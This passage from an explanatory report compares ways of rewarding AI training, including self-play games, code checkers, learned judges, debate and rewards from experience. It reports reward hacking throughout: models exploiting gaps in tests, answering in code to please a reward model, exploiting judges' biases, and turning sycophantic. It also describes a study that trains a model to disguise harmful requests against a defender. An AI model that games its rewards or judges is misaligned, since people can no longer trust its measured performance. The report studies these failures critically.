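Part of Karpathy's argument is now out of date because automatic checking has improved. His post listed four tasks for which an objective reward was hard to define: summarising an article, answering an ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. Developers can now reward code rewriting with automatic tests, which are closer to the result of a game, though programs can exploit gaps in the tests. Rewards for the other three tasks still depend largely on someone's judgement.

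### People as judges and people as opponents

A reward from winning can also involve people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a version of AlphaZero that never plays itself. Its developers hire people online, from complete beginners to experts, and the program learns only from games against them. The people clearly affect what the program learns, but Byrnes argues it would be misleading to say they train it. The program learns to exploit the weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strategies none of them would have thought of, rather than to imitate them, follow their advice or do what they want.

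In RLHF, a person who wants more of some behaviour can simply choose the answer that shows more of it. An opponent's only way to reward a behaviour is to lose on purpose when the program shows it. Byrnes points out several difficulties with this:

- The reward shrinks as the program gets ahead. If it has a 60% chance of winning, throwing the game is worth 40 percentage points to it. At 99%, throwing the game is worth only 1 point.
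- Partial credit is hard to give. When the program comes close to the desired behaviour, the opponent would have to play slightly worse, by just the right amount.
- Some behaviour extends over a whole game. An opponent who wants a cautious style has no obvious moment at which to reward it.

The adversary that beat KataGo is a real example of the same effect, with a program in place of the people. It trained only on games against one opponent and learned to exploit that opponent's blind spot instead of learning to play Go well. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program designed to find an opponent's weaknesses from the history of earlier hands and exploit them. It won significantly more against deliberately flawed players while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies.

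Playing against a varied group of humans would also teach the program some real skill, because a trick that works on beginners will often fail against experts. But once the program beat every expert nearly every time, it would learn little more from the results. The games would also take an impractical amount of human time. At half an hour per game, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run would take human opponents about 2.5 million hours.

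As earlier sections showed, judges, like opponents, have weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit. Unlike opponents, judges can also ask for behaviour that has nothing to do with winning. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons in Enduro to teach an agent to drive level with the other cars. It stayed almost exactly alongside them for much of the race, though changes in the background disrupted this. The game rewards overtaking, so training on the score would not have encouraged this behaviour.

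## Competitive rewards for language models

The rules of Go determine who has won, but most uses of a language model have no such rules. Developers who want to train a language model by self-play must therefore choose whether the reward comes from the rules of a game, a program that checks answers, a learned judge or the model itself. Researchers call all four "self-play" because one model takes both sides, but only the first two can correct the model without relying on a model's evaluation.

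### The rules of a game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three small text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with very few cards) and a negotiation over resources. A training step runs as follows:

1. The system picks a game, and the same model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. The game program applies the moves. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
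3. For each game and each side, the system keeps a running average of past results and subtracts it from the new result.
4. Training makes everything a player wrote more likely if the difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The third step corrects for advantages such as moving first. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win from that side counts as 0.7 and a win from the other side as 1.3. Without this step, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

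With the correction, training on three simple games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Models that had already received more training improved less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason step by step gained 1.4.

The team compared self-play with two alternatives. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, brought the 4B model to 39.7%. Playing against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, raised the win rate from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less than self-play did. Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting its opponent. The smaller gain in reasoning is better evidence of exploitation, because a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often.

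*SPIRAL* depended on games that people had written. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write new games inside templates whose reward code the model could not change. A second model then programmed each game from the same description, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. This produced 26 new games, which together with the three originals gave 336 variants.

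There are so many variants that each comes up too rarely for a reliable running average. The team's method, CRAB, blends the other results from the same game and side in the current batch with a forecast based on the game's rules and size. If four other results average 0.5 and the forecast is 0.1, CRAB's usual settings give them equal weight, so it subtracts their average, 0.3, from the player's result. It also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position already was.

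The GameSmith models first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself and then played against themselves. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Imitating non-game reasoning instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
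| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 61.8% |

Most of the improvement came from copying a larger model's reasoning. When the team kept only the moves, without the reasoning, the 4B model's score fell to 28.8%, well below its starting score. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. With *SPIRAL*'s running averages in place of CRAB, the effect of self-play ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.7.

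Neither study gave a comparison model the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. The studies show that a reward for winning can improve reasoning, but not that it works better than other rewards a program can compute.

### A program that checks answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let a model set its own problems. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and Python, the programming language, supplies the correct answers:

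1. The proposer sees some earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and has to supply the third. When the missing part is the program, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.
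4. Python checks the solver's answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
5. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
6. Training updates the model on both roles.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, 0.875 if it succeeds on one, and 0 if it succeeds on none. The reward is therefore highest for problems that are only just solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

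Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8% to 46.8%. It raised the score of a version specialised in code from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best of the earlier models, all trained on problems selected by people. However, that earlier model had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6% after training on 57,000 selected problems, so the human-selected problems gave the better result from the same starting point.

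To test the proposer's contribution, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems. The ordinary version still reached 45.4%, so rewarding the proposer for hard problems accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points.

### A learned judge

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a Python program can check, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to score answers instead. The language model first acts as challenger and writes a batch of instructions, then acts as solver and writes several answers to each. Training reinforces answers that score above the average for their instruction. It also reinforces instructions whose answers have an average score below that of the whole batch. If the answers to one instruction average 2 points and those to another average 4, the challenger learns to write more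 instructions like the first.

This contest could produce nonsensical exchanges. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. The team therefore added a quality score of up to 7 points from the original language model to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer constant-sum, because both players gained from a sensible exchange.

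The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval. The starting win rate was 33.3%, since a model compared with itself would win, lose and tie equally often. Self-play raised it to 40.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts raised it to 40.9%. Self-play therefore did almost as well without the existing prompts, but it still needed a judge. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's quality limits how good the model can become.

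Running self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate further, from 40.9% to 43.1%. The team did not continue the ordinary training for the same additional time, so the gain may not be due to self-play.

Safety training fits a contest more naturally, because people really do try to trick chatbots. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender:

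1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
2. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender gains by avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's payoff in this game is the exact opposite.
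5. Both roles earn a little extra for using the right format, and the attacker for keeping the original request's intent.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The team also proves that at a Nash equilibrium the judge rates every answer as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. If some request drew an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would keep using that request, and the defender would do better by refusing.

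Real training stops well short of that equilibrium. Self-play training lowered the success rate of disguised harmful requests against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 74.2% to 37.2% on one benchmark, while training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks lowered it to 50.5%. Both versions also received ordinary supervised training, and total training time was about equal where the team compared it. On another benchmark of known jailbreak prompts, the two versions did about equally well (10.6% and 10.4%). An adaptive attack spread over several messages still succeeded against the self-play model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

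Training against a defender that was still learning also kept the attacks varied. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic eventually made up 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The defender also improved on tests scored by other judges, so its gains did not come only from fooling WildGuard.

### The model as its own judge

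In R-Zero, a method from 2025, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers each question several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The question-writer gets the highest reward when half of the attempts match that answer, and a lower reward when its questions are repetitive. Treating majority answers as correct can reinforce confident mistakes, as an earlier section showed.

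Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found another problem when they reran R-Zero. A measure of how varied the questions were fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. The questions also became harder to answer, which the team attributes mostly to their length.

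Their own method, R-Few, shows the question-writer up to five human-approved examples at a time, mixes such examples into training, and trains only on questions of medium difficulty. With about 11,600 examples available, R-Few raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on nine reasoning tests from 49.9% to 56.7%, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero. A model trained on all 232,000 examples scored 56.0%. A small amount of human data was enough to keep the questions varied and their length stable.

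Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) doesn't fit neatly into any of the four groups, because the winner of each contest is decided in advance. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with prompts that already have good answers. The previous version of the model answers each prompt, and training treats the existing answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser, using a loss function much like that of DPO. The new version then writes the losing answers for the next round. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the existing ones, training has nothing left to correct, so the quality of the existing answers limits how much the model can improve.

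SPIN is therefore closer to imitation than to self-play in Go, but it can still use data efficiently. After one round it roughly matched DPO training on 62,000 new examples, and after the second round it did better on most tests.

### How much the competition adds

The closest comparison in each study indicates roughly how much improvement would have happened without the full contest. All figures are average test scores, except for the win rates in the fourth row and the share of successful attacks in the last row, where lower is better.

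| Method and starting model | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% from imitating a larger model's games |
| GameSmith, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 64.9% | 62.5% without self-play |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 46.8% | 45.4% without training the proposer |
| Language Self-Play, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.3% | 40.6% | 40.9% from ordinary training on existing prompts |
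| R-Few, Qwen3-8B-Base (mathematics) | 63.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% without training the question-writer |
| Attacker–defender, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.2% | 37.2% | 50.5% from training the defender alone |

In every row, the comparison achieves more than half of the improvement. Each comparison removes something different, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. (For R-Few, the paper's text also gives a smaller loss, 1.9 points instead of 3.0.) But the comparisons suggest that much of the reported benefit of self-play comes from a good teacher, reliable answers or simply more training. The more distinctive benefit of competition is a continuing supply of problems at about the right difficulty.

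These models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and five of the six come from the Qwen family. An earlier section described a Qwen model that improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so the gains may not carry over to other models. *SPIRAL* reported a gain of only 2 points on Llama.

### Games where both players can win

In a two-player constant-sum game, a program that has learned an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. This is why a Go program can beat people without accounting for how they play. The guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate.

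Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a corridor. They can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. A program trained with copies of itself will settle on one side and succeed every time in training. If it settles on the left and 90% of people keep right, it will collide with nine people out of ten, and nothing in its training would reveal the problem.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found the same effect in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. They tested agents in five kitchen layouts. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, who did not move as the agents predicted. Agents trained with a model fitted to recordings of human players generally coordinated better with people.

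The remedy does not require human data. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with many different self-play partners, including early, unskilled versions of those partners. It scored higher with people than an agent trained only with itself, and people preferred it as a partner. An agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt to its partner, but it cannot learn from this variety which convention people use.

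Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for Europe, combines competition and cooperation. Only one player can conquer the board, but players need allies to make much progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with agents trained on human games.

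A year later the same group added a penalty for straying from a policy that imitated people, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, came first and third in the Elo ratings in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiated in ordinary language, used a similar approach. Over 40 online games it averaged 25.8% of the available points, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%.

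Helping a user is more like the shared kitchen than like Go, because the user and the model succeed together. Many different conventions about how long an answer should be, what "soon" means, or when to ask a question would work equally well if both sides shared them. Two copies of a model could end up sharing abbreviations that no reader would understand. The model can learn its users' existing conventions from human data.

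### What a result leaves out

The reasoning tests in these studies all have known answers. Neither these tests nor wins at noughts and crosses show whether a model writes useful summaries or kind replies. A developer could turn summarising into a game by having a second model answer questions about the original article using only the summary. The reward would then measure how much information the summary contained, so a one-sentence summary would score poorly even though a busy reader may prefer it.

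Someone has to decide which questions the second model should answer, and that decision requires the judgement that the game was supposed to replace. The letter of condolence from the start of this report also requires judgement, because two models can each write one but no rule determines which letter wins.

### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and each can attack the other's claims. The game is constant-sum, but a judge decides who gets the reward, so the debaters still compete for the judge's approval. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy would be to tell the truth, even when the judge could not have found it alone.

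They illustrated the idea with a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, so part of the benefit came from the evidence they supplied.

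Unlike the two experiments above, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained language models to debate by self-play. On a similar reading task, training models to win debates made a language-model judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. As a control, they trained models to persuade the judge without an opponent, and this did not make the judge more accurate.

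That control resembles the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model trained to argue for its answer without opposition made human raters less accurate. The two studies suggest that judges' accuracy depends on whether the model trains against an opponent. The evidence is limited, since the 4-point gain is small and the judge in the self-play study was a language model. An opponent also cannot remove a bias that both debaters can exploit. For example, if judges favour confident speakers, both debaters will learn to sound confident.

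### Reward from experience

In April 2025, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning argued that human judgement should give up its central place in training. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the case in these steps:

1. In RLHF, a person judges an action before its consequences are known. They call this "human prejudgement".
2. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, so its ability usually hits a ceiling.
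3. The world supplies other signals, such as exam results, heart rates, energy use or the strength of a new material. A reward based on these can favour an idea that no expert would have approved.
4. Agents can collect such experience on a far larger scale than people can supply judgements. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs that people had written and generated another 100 million.

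People still provide feedback in this scheme. A user who says whether a cake tasted good reports a consequence, whereas an expert who rates the recipe predicts one. Silver and Sutton also propose using a neural network to choose and combine the signals to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the network chose badly, the user's satisfaction would be used to adjust it.

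The second step is sound only when a rater cannot recognise a good result, as with a mid-game Go position. In the Atari experiments, raters could recognise one, and they trained agents to drive better than an expert player just by comparing clips. The distinction between judging an action and judging its consequences is more useful. It would have helped in the booking experiment described earlier, where the simulated users would have rated a false confirmation differently after arriving at the station.

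Measured consequences are still proxies. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach tricks for passing the exam, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* includes "likes" in its list of possible signals. Some consequences, such as those of pension advice, also arrive too late to train on. If the user's satisfaction ultimately determines the reward, the problems of RLHF return. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that giving users' approval too much influence can make a model sycophantic.

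Steven Byrnes replied to the essay in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks the proposal does not settle how to choose a reward that produces an agent people would want. He is concerned with future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning than the reasoning models of 2025 did.

Andrej Karpathy called reward functions "super sus" because models game them so easily, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. But he saw promise in training language models in environments where they can act and see what happens. He thinks the main difficulty is building enough good, varied environments.

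Several results above support combining human judgement with other rewards instead of replacing it. A small set of human-approved examples kept R-Few's questions from degenerating, and imitating human players made the Diplomacy agents fit to play with people. NVIDIA's models, described in the first section, learn from checkable tasks and then from human preferences. Rewarding a model for winning or passing tests can make it more capable than its raters, and human ratings add a reward for qualities that no test measures.

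A policy trained on a combination of rewards can still exploit the weakest one, because combining rewards does not cancel their errors. Developers therefore have to know how each reward tends to fail.

| | Human ratings | Game results | Verifiable rewards | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which answer people prefer | Who won, against a particular opponent | Whether an answer passes a check | Whether an answer fits the model's own opinion |
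| Typical error | Shared biases and missed mistakes | A win that depends on the opponent's blind spot | A right answer in an unexpected format fails, or a wrong one passes weak tests | A confident mistake counts as correct |
| Can the policy exploit it? | Yes, by misleading the reward model or the rater | Rarely the result itself, but often a fixed opponent | Yes, if the check has gaps | Yes, and the errors change as the policy changes |
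| Supply of data | Limited by raters' time or the number of users | As many games as computing power allows | Limited by the supply of checkable problems, though models can write more | Practically unlimited, but variety can collapse |
| Tasks covered | Anything a person can judge | Contests with clear rules | Mainly mathematics and code | Any task, but least reliable where the model knows least |
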